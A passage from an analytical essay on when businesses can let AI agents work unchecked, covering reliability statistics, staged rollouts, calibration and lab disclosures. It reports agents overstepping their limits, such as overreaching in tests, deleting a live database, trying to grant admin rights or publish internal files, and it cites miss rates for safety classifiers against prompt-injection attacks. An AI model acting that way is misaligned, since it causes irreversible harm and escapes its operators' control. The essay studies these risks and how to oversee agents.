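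Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its scores, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The way the team built the score partly explains this narrow range. Most models already handled broken tools well, so they had little room to improve. The least accurate model ranked fifth for consistency of outcomes, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

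The four newest models on the tracker (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a concern for a business that uses agents to handle refunds.

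Evidence on later models is less direct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. The test measured the quality of the work more than its consistency, but the result is another reason not to infer from a high benchmark score that an agent can work unchecked.

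### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts and its failures are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to succeed on about 99.4% of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a single job with eight steps that all have to be right.

Failures may not be independent, though. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5% also averages 95%, and it would succeed in all eight attempts on 95% of tasks. An agent that averages 95% could therefore succeed in all eight attempts on anywhere from 66% to 95% of tasks, and a company has to repeat the same tasks to find out where it falls. Some benchmarks instead count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That measure suits a programmer who will pick the best of several drafts, but not a company whose agent makes payments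 unsupervised, because nobody chooses among the attempts before the money is sent.

### Task length at 50% and at 80%

The best-known measure of what agents can do, METR's time horizon, uses an even lower bar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The same model's 80% horizon was only a little over one hour.

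Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most unchecked work. The refund shop, for example, loses money once the agent wrongly pays more than one request in ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Opus 4.6's two figures gives a 99% horizon of well under a minute. That extrapolation is too rough to take literally, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon implies little about unsupervised use.

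Giving the agent shorter tasks may not help much either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI.

METR's tasks are also tidier than office work, since they are self-contained, mostly involve software, and can be scored by a program. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in the human task times wouldn't close a gap that large, since they could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to ErnestScribbler (2026) in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

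METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving where a program can check the result but did worse where the work takes judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A published score is least informative for work that is hard to check, which is also where a company would most like to rely on one.

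### The rule of three

A company therefore has to count errors in its own work. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n checked cases with no errors, a company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

The shop can stop checking its $60 invoices after 30 clean cases, because checking them pays only if the agent gets more than one in ten wrong. For the $5,000 invoices, the break-even error rate is about 0.1%, so the shop needs about 3,000 clean cases. Checking that many at $4 each costs $12,000 and takes more than a year if only 50 such invoices arrive each week.

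A good agent can easily fail this test. One with an error rate of 0.05%, half the break-even rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A single error shouldn't disqualify it, but the shop then needs a longer record, about 4,700 cases with one error or 6,300 with two. The shop shouldn't restart the count after every error, because a bad agent would then eventually pass.

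The 95% confidence level is a convention, and how strictly to apply it depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the shop stopped checking its $5,000 invoices and the true error rate was 0.2%, it would be about $4 worse off per invoice. A business could reasonably take that risk with somewhat less evidence, as long as it kept checking a sample. Where one error could ruin the firm, 3,000 clean cases are far too few, and hard limits protect it better than a longer record would.

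### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation is valid only if the clerk finds every error. If the clerk catches 80% of errors, the shop needs 3,750 apparently clean cases to show an error rate below 0.1%. It needs 7,500 if the clerk catches 40%, and about 22,000 if the clerk catches 13.6%, as Claude Code's testers did. If the clerk never catches a certain kind of error, no number of clean cases is enough. The shop therefore has to measure the clerk's detection rate with planted errors before it can interpret a clean record.

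Some errors also take time to surface. If unpaid suppliers complain after 30 days, this month's invoices will show no complaints even if the agent mishandled them, so the shop should count only invoices old enough for a complaint to have arrived.

The record also applies only to similar work. The agent's 2% error rate holds only while a tenth of the invoices are smudged. If a new supplier raises that share to 30%, the error rate rises to 5%, even though the agent is as good as before. The shop would do better to keep a separate count for each type of invoice, although each count grows more slowly. With 600 error-free cases for each of five types, the shop can put an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall error rate, but only 0.5% on the rate for any one type.

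A set of cases provides less evidence of reliability when errors share a cause. If the agent's mistakes mostly happen when a supplier changes its invoice format, 3,000 invoices from ten suppliers that kept the same format are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent cases.

### Widening the agent's permissions

A staged rollout lets the shop collect this evidence while limiting the damage.

**In a parallel run**, the agent processes every invoice but can't pay any. The clerk enters the same invoices without seeing the agent's answers, and a program lists the differences for someone to settle. Because the clerk can't defer to the agent, this record is better than a record of approvals. It also adds little work, since the clerk was already entering the invoices. The shop can also run the same invoices through the agent several times and reword the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest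 that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the pilot.

**Act with approval.** The agent prepares real payments, and the clerk approves each one. This can expose problems that didn't appear in the pilot, such as paying twice after a connection fails. The shop plants errors to measure how many the clerk catches.

Under **act with sampling**, the agent pays and the clerk reviews a random tenth of payments, before the money leaves if possible. Evidence builds up a tenth as fast, so 3,000 reviews take 30,000 payments. The agent shouldn't choose the sample, because it would leave out the mistakes it doesn't recognise.

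When the agent **acts alone with limits**, the clerk stops reviewing routine payments, and the payment system caps each payment and the daily total and allows payments only to known suppliers. The shop still needs a small random audit, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent has got worse.

Moving to the next stage should depend on the number of cases rather than the time elapsed, because a quiet month may contain very little evidence. Different types of invoice can also be at different stages. The $60 invoices might reach the last stage within weeks, while the $5,000 ones stay with the clerk.

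### When to step back

The shop should decide in advance which results will restore a check, since a manager who has come to depend on the agent will be tempted to explain away bad ones. Suppose the clerk samples 200 small invoices a week and the agent normally gets 0.5% wrong, or an average of one per sample. A week with five or more errors would happen by chance only about once in five years, so five is a reasonable trigger for restoring approval. If the error rate rose to 3%, the sample would reach the trigger in the first week about 70% of the time. The shop should also restore approval after one serious error, such as a payment to a fraudster, or if the clerk starts catching a smaller share of planted errors, because the sample is then no longer a reliable measure.

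Restoring a check should be quicker than removing one. The payment system can require approval again the same afternoon, but only for the affected type of invoice, and the shop can relax the requirement later if the alarm was false.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. When a company changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, it should document the change and retest whatever the change affects, even if no errors have appeared.

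A new model can behave very differently from the old one. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were permitted to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That update was an improvement, but a company that had built its checks around the older model's behavior would have had to start measuring again. An update can also improve accuracy but make something else worse. On GAIA, some of the most recent models in Rabanser and colleagues' study were worse than earlier ones at telling their own successes from their failures.

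Frequent model updates make the rule of three very hard to satisfy for rare, expensive work. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time the shop would check about 550 of its $5,000 invoices, enough to put the error rate below about 0.5% but not 0.1%. If it switched to each new model, it would never reach the 3,000 checks needed for 0.1% on live work alone.

The shop can partly solve this by saving old invoices with their correct answers and testing every new version on them before it goes live. The agent might take a few hours to process three thousand saved invoices. The test won't show how the new version handles live systems or unfamiliar suppliers, and the saved answers will still contain any errors that everyone missed the first time. It is therefore sensible to require approval again for a short time after each update, even if the new version does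 well on the saved invoices. For payments this large and rare, keeping the clerk may cost less than gathering enough evidence to remove the check.

### Letting the agent's confidence decide

The shop could also keep the check only for when the agent is unsure. By the break-even rule, a $60 invoice should go to the clerk when its chance of error is above 10%, so the agent could pay it without a check if it is at least 90% confident. For a $5,000 invoice, it would have to be 99.9% confident.

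This works only if the agent's confidence has both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so an agent is right on 90% of the cases where it states 90%. Discrimination, the predictability metric in the table above, means that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong and states 98% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which invoices to check.

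Suppose the agent marks 100 of 1,000 small invoices as doubtful, and those 100 contain 14 of its 20 errors. Checking a doubtful invoice costs $4 and saves $5.60 on average. If the agent had marked 100 invoices at random, they would contain about two errors, and each check would save only 80 cents on average. Sending the clerk the doubtful invoices may also make the clerk more alert, because about one in seven contains an error, compared with one in fifty if they were chosen at random.

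Current models vary in how well their confidence distinguishes their successes from their failures. On Princeton's tracker, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, the best discrimination score is 0.75, and the most accurate model scores only 0.54. Calibration has improved more, but even the best-calibrated model's stated confidence differs from its actual success rate by an average of 7 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to distinguish a 99.9% success rate from a 99% one.

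The shop can correct poor calibration itself. If the agent is right on 92% of the invoices where it states 99% confidence, the shop can treat "99%" as 92%. Relabelling can't correct poor discrimination, because it doesn't change which invoices the agent is most confident about.

To set a threshold, the shop would group past invoices by the agent's stated confidence and count the errors in each group. A few dozen cases near the threshold can be enough for the $60 invoices. For the $5,000 invoices, the shop would need about 3,000 clean cases in the most confident group, because the rule of three still applies within that group.

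Pan, Hong and Xie count a handover to a person as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. The shop shouldn't count such a handover as a failure, but it shouldn't count it as a clean case either, since the agent never finished the work. It also has to keep auditing a few of the invoices the agent handled with high confidence, because some of those may be wrong.

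## How should labs communicate suitable levels of autonomy?

The online shop needs about 3,000 clean cases before it can stop checking its $5,000 invoices, and a new model may make the old record much less useful. The lab that built the model could run 3,000 test invoices in an afternoon, and it can learn from the failures of thousands of customers. Labs are therefore in a good position to help customers decide how much an agent should do alone. But most of what they publish describes the model rather than the task the shop has to make a decision about.

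### What system cards report

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, behaviour and known risks. Some of the tests are relevant to unsupervised work, such as one in OpenAI's cards for its coding models, which have included a test of whether the model avoids destroying the user's data. Another relevant result is that overreaching fell from 48% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

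A customer could reasonably conclude that the later model needs less watching on this point. But the test conditions were unusual, so 48% isn't an estimate of how often an agent would overreach in ordinary use. The zero doesn't guarantee that the customer's agent will never overreach, because that agent will have different tools and instructions.

Labs seem to write system cards mainly for researchers and regulators. A shop owner may read in one that a model obeyed hidden instructions in 1% of attempts. The owner still has to work out whether a stranger's invoice could contain such instructions and, if so, whether a clerk should approve the payment.

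The 2025 AI Agent Index documented 30 agents and found that most developers shared little information about safety and evaluations. A company that builds an agent on another lab's model can point to that model's system card, but the card doesn't cover the tools the company has added.

### Advice on which tasks to delegate

Product documentation can be closer to what the shop needs. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* is a guide for customers of Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work. Customers divide a workflow into steps and judge each one by how repetitive it is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would spot a mistake, and how much speed matters. They then automate each step with human review, do it themselves with Copilot's help, or keep it entirely human-led.

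Unlike IMDA's risk factors and the MIT matrix, these criteria include whether anyone would notice a mistake. Microsoft's example is a wrong spreadsheet formula, which is hard to spot and might justify doing the work by hand.

Microsoft also suggests that people might keep doing a step themselves if it is too urgent for anyone to review an agent's work. Ghanem would let an agent handle some urgent steps, within limits that a person has set in advance. Microsoft's advice seems right for an urgent email to a customer, and Ghanem's for a security agent that blocks an address for an hour.

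The guide offers little to a company that wants to stop checking agents' work. Microsoft expects a person to review even routine status reports before sharing them. The main exception is routine reminders and notifications, which an agent may send while people monitor the results "as needed". Microsoft gives no error rates, so a customer can't tell whether reviewing a weekly report would catch one mistake a month or one a year. Microsoft suggests asking Copilot how risky a task is and how easily someone could detect errors in it. The answer might include a risk the customer had overlooked, but the customer would be relying on the product to predict its own mistakes.

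### Rules for the model's behaviour

Labs also publish rules for how their models should behave, including when an agent should stop and ask. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude leaves much of this to the model's judgement. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to keep working in ways that are easy to reverse. Anthropic asks for special caution before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people Claude works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked.

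OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own products within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants models to follow this order even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

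A year before the October 2026 update to its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already asked its models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask questions where appropriate. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the update added that a model should check with a user who might regret the request after thinking about it. It also added that a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by having another agent do what is forbidden, and should actively support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down.

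OpenAI also tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly said otherwise. This rule would have been useful at PocketOS, where an agent working in a test environment deleted the live database.

Another change could weaken protection for third parties. The rule about controlling and communicating side effects used to be at the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, but it is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he consulted an AI model whose assessment was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Either way, a company shouldn't depend on the rule to protect shared files, because the employee making the request may be able to waive it.

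Microsoft has drafted a code that would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to regard any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). An agent that completed a task by breaking the code would therefore have failed, however good the result. Microsoft intends the code for future models, so it isn't a guide to the products customers use today.

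Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Good judgement may work better in unforeseen situations, but a customer can test a rule more easily, for example by setting up 100 cases in which the agent has to break the rule to finish the job and counting how often it does. It is harder to test whether an agent pauses whenever a pause would be worthwhile, because people disagree about when that is. OpenAI's rules leave some of this uncertainty too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

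All of these documents describe how a lab wants its models to behave, but customers can't assume that the models do. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI could make the Spec much more useful to customers by publishing how often each model follows its rules on asking, side effects and delegation.

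### Defaults as advice

Every user gets the default settings, including the many who will never read a system card or a behaviour document. If a product starts in a mode where the agent acts without asking, users will reasonably assume that the company considers that mode suitable for ordinary work.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two positions are compatible, because most coding sessions don't involve such changes and the classifier blocks many of the changes that do come up. But the default also applies to people who have never seen the announcement, and the recommendation comes near the end of that long text, so the people who would benefit most from it are probably the least likely to read it.

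Anthropic based the decision on whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is sensible for a default that millions of people will use, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safe enough for a particular company. A team that reviews commands carefully, or whose agent can delete customers' records, might need a stricter setting.

The default also depended on the type of account. Anthropic changed it first for individual and Team plans, and delayed the change for Enterprise customers so their administrators could review it. A freelancer and a bank could therefore have started with different levels of autonomy on the same model, even if both were editing a harmless test project. The delay had little to do with either customer's tolerance for undetected errors.

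A better default would depend on what the agent can access. When a user connects an agent to a new system, the product could ask whether the system is live and whether the user can restore its data. If the system is live and the user can't restore its data, the agent would need approval to change anything there, but it could still work freely elsewhere. Users will sometimes answer incorrectly, so the product should also assume that an unfamiliar system is live. This would put Anthropic's advice about live systems into the settings, where more people would follow it.

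### What customers still can't find out

Even a customer who reads everything labs publish will have trouble estimating how many errors would go undetected. Labs mostly publish the share of bad actions that a safeguard misses, but the estimate also depends on how often the agent attempts a bad action.

Suppose a classifier checks 2,000 actions a week by a company's coding agent, and one in 1,000, or two a week, exceeds what the user wanted. If the classifier misses 7% of these overreaching actions, about one gets through every seven weeks, compared with about one a week if it misses 54%. If only one in 10,000 actions overreaches, a tenth as many get through in either case. The published miss rates don't include how often the agent overreaches.

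Anthropic reports in a customer story that the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto. Some of those blocks were probably unnecessary, but nobody has published how many.

Incident reports could provide some of the missing information. OpenAI has published cases of misbehaviour by its agents, and Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of the company's computing cluster and queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only billing access, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

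These examples are useful because a company can check whether its own agent could do something similar. But in all three the safeguard worked, and they were chosen for an announcement that promotes it. A customer would learn more from the harmful actions that got through. For each one, a lab could report the type of action, the model and settings, who noticed the harm and when, and whether anyone undid it. The lab should also report how many actions of that type its agents took, since ten failures in a thousand actions are much worse than ten in a million.

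Even complete reports would include only failures that someone noticed. To estimate how many failures went unnoticed, the lab would have to examine a random sample of finished work, which takes more effort than collecting complaints.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that outside organisations issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The certifier could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

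The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent doesn't act above a certain level of autonomy. The certifier would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's technical details so that other developers and agents could read it. If the model, tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update could go through a faster procedure.

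Feng and colleagues suggest choosing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, it repeats the tasks while the tester gives approvals and rejections, as a level 4 user would. The tester becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches that success rate.

The certified level depends heavily on the accuracy target. Suppose the refund agent settles 970 of 1,000 requests correctly alone, and 992 when a clerk approves refunds above $50. It would be certified for level 5, working alone, if the target were 95%, but only for level 4, with the clerk's approval, if the target were 99%. If the eight errors that remain at level 4 are wrongful refunds on wholesale orders, where the shop can tolerate only one in a thousand, neither level is good enough.

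The certificate would establish that an agent consults its user as often as its level implies, while the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends on its capability. An agent might ask for approval as designed and still be too inaccurate for the job. The tester is also likely to be more alert than a busy clerk, so the agent could pass with help that its real users wouldn't provide.

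Certificates would still be useful for verifying that an agent stops where its developer says it will. A customer who puts a checkpoint before every payment needs to know that the agent can't pay without reaching it. Certificates would be less useful for deciding whether the checkpoint is necessary.

### Operating domains and instructions for use

Car makers are more specific about where automation works. Under the SAE standard for driving automation, each system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to function. The domain might include motorways in daylight but exclude snow.

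An agent's domain could specify the types, maximum length and languages of the documents it handles, the tools it may use and who can send it input. For the shop's invoice agent, the domain might cover typed English invoices for up to $1,000 from suppliers already on file. This is more useful to the shop than an autonomy level, because a clerk can check whether an invoice falls within it.

A domain works only if something stops the agent when a task falls outside it. A car can use sensors to detect rain, but an agent may not recognise that an invoice is unusual. The shop should therefore use ordinary software to enforce as much of the domain as possible. A program can easily detect a new supplier or an amount above $1,000, but a misleading invoice from a known supplier is harder to detect.

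The EU's AI Act will similarly require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could affect its performance and the human oversight it needs. Companies that use these systems will have to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the systems. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

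Most coding and invoice agents won't count as high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use may become the provider and have to write the instructions itself, and it would then need much of the same information from the lab. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them some documentation of capabilities and limitations, but that isn't the same as providing error rates for a particular task.

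### A specimen statement

Labs could combine the best parts of these proposals without waiting for a law. A statement for Claude Code's auto mode, based on figures that Anthropic and outside researchers have already published, might look like this:

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code in auto mode |
| What the tests covered | Whether the classifier stops dangerous or unauthorised actions, and whether hidden instructions succeed |
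| Dangerous commands missed | 11% of 1,053 (August 2026) |
| Synthetic attacks missed | 7% (August 2026) |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 (March 2026) |
| Forbidden actions missed after an unclear request | 54% of 24 (November 2026) |
| Hidden instructions that succeeded | 0 of 720 attempts, from 72 scenarios tried ten times each (version 2.1.205 with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, July 2026) |
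| Not tested | Whether the finished code is correct, the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension, overreaching that nobody noticed, and the customer's own tools |
| No approval needed for each action | Edits to a project under version control, if the agent can't reach live systems |
| A person should review | High-stakes changes to live systems, and any request whose limits the user hasn't stated |
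| Expires | When the model, the classifier or the agent's tools change |

Only part of the entry on human review is Anthropic's own advice. The advice on unclear requests follows from the high miss rate in that row, and the entry on actions that need no approval reflects how auto mode already treats edits.

Each figure needs its context. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. But ten tries at one scenario may nearly always give the same result. In the worst case, the 720 attempts count as only 72 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 4%. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might do better. Anthropic warns that its 7% shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do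 unprompted.

This statement has expired by its own terms, since Anthropic has released newer models. Figures can also go out of date before a lab publishes them. Anthropic compared auto mode with the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex, where 5.83% of the attacks succeeded, and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before.

A strict expiry rule would leave customers with no valid statement for much of the year unless labs repeated the tests before each release. Asking labs to do this seems reasonable, because the tests already exist and labs can run most of them automatically. The experiment with 1,053 human testers would be expensive to repeat, but its main finding about people doesn't depend on the model.

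A single overall score would depend mostly on the mix of tests, though it would be easier to understand and to compare between products. The four miss rates in the table average about 22%, which is far above the rate for obviously dangerous commands and far below the rate for unclear requests. Few people will read the full table, so the product could show the relevant row when a user changes a setting. For example, it could warn about unclear requests when someone gives the agent access to shared files.

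### Can a lab judge a workflow it can't see?

One objection is that a suitable level of autonomy depends on the customer. A lab doesn't know whether the shop keeps good backups, how much loss it can tolerate or whether its clerk is good at spotting errors. Zheng and colleagues argue that an organisation can set an agent's allowed autonomy only by examining the model, the software around it and the organisation's own procedures. The organisation also should not allow more autonomy than it is prepared to be accountable for.

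In their procedure, an organisation starts from the highest autonomy that the agent's capability allows and moves down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the organisation redesigns the system. A lab could share this work by supplying much of the evidence about capability, but only the customer can judge whether the risk is acceptable.

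So a lab should report error rates instead of writing "suitable for unsupervised invoice processing". For example, it could write that the agent misread 0.5% of 10,000 typed invoices and 15% of 1,000 smudged ones. The shop could then put those figures into the break-even rule with its own losses and costs. The lab could also release some of its test cases so that customers could run them with their own tools and instructions. It would have to keep others private, or developers would tune their agents to pass.

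The objection is also weaker when the lab makes the whole product. A lab that sells only access to a model may know very little about how customers use it. But Anthropic designs Claude Code's permissions, classifier and defaults, so it can test them together. According to *Responsible AI in 2026*, Microsoft divides its internal requirements among models, platform services and applications, based on its role in each. Labs could divide their statements to customers in the same way, and the company that assembles the final agent would be responsible for testing the combination.

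### Who would customers believe?

Labs earn more when customers use agents more, so they have a reason to recommend too much autonomy. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Labs also have a reason to recommend too little autonomy in their formal documents, where caution loses them few sales and may protect them in court, so a lab can offer a permissive default along with a cautious manual.

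Outside testing helps with the first problem. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions on scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Apollo Research also withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic, and these showed that the strengthened classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught.

Both tests were part of arrangements with Anthropic, which published the results. A lab could hire a lenient tester or leave out a bad result. Customers would have more reason to trust the figures if the lab announced each test in advance and agreed to publish the results whatever they were. They also need tests by people the lab didn't choose. The highest miss rates for auto mode came from independent researchers, who tested a kind of request that Anthropic hadn't focused on.

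An insurer would have a stronger reason than a lab to be accurate about the risk, because it loses money if it underestimates it. It could charge less to a company that keeps separate backups or limits its agent's access, and over time the claims filed with it would show which statements were reliable. But thousands of companies may use the same model, so they can have losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, it will usually pay between 4 and 16 claims a year, or $200,000 to $800,000. If the errors all come from the same bad model update, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50 million in one year out of a hundred. The average is $500,000 either way, but a small insurer might not survive the second case. So insurers will probably cap what they pay or exclude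 some failures, and early premiums will be partly guesswork because there are few past claims.

### Who pays when the statement is wrong?

A statement about autonomy can also become a way to blame the customer. Microsoft tells Copilot users that delegating work to AI "doesn't transfer accountability" and that work produced by an agent is still their own. This is reasonable advice for employees, who shouldn't be able to excuse a careless report by saying Copilot wrote it. But if a lab tells customers to review everything, it can answer any complaint by saying they didn't review enough. The advice would also be useless, since a company that reviewed everything carefully might save no time.

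The specimen deals with this by listing both the actions that need approval and those that don't. If a lab has told customers they needn't approve edits to a project, it can't easily blame a customer for failing to approve one. Specific figures also expose the lab to some risk, because a customer who relies on a false error rate that the lab stated carelessly might have a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada. The lab's contract may exclude that claim, and a court might enforce such a term more readily against a business customer than against a traveller.

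Labs may publish as little as possible about suitable autonomy if their statements expose them to liability. A fairer contract would divide losses according to the conditions in the lab's statement. The lab would pay part of the loss, up to a limit, if an agent failed within the tested conditions and the customer had carried out the recommended reviews. The customer would bear the rest, along with any loss outside those conditions. They would still argue about which conditions applied, so they would need records of the model version, settings and approvals. If a lab refused to cover even a small share of the loss for a task it called suitable, the customer would have good reason to keep checking that task.
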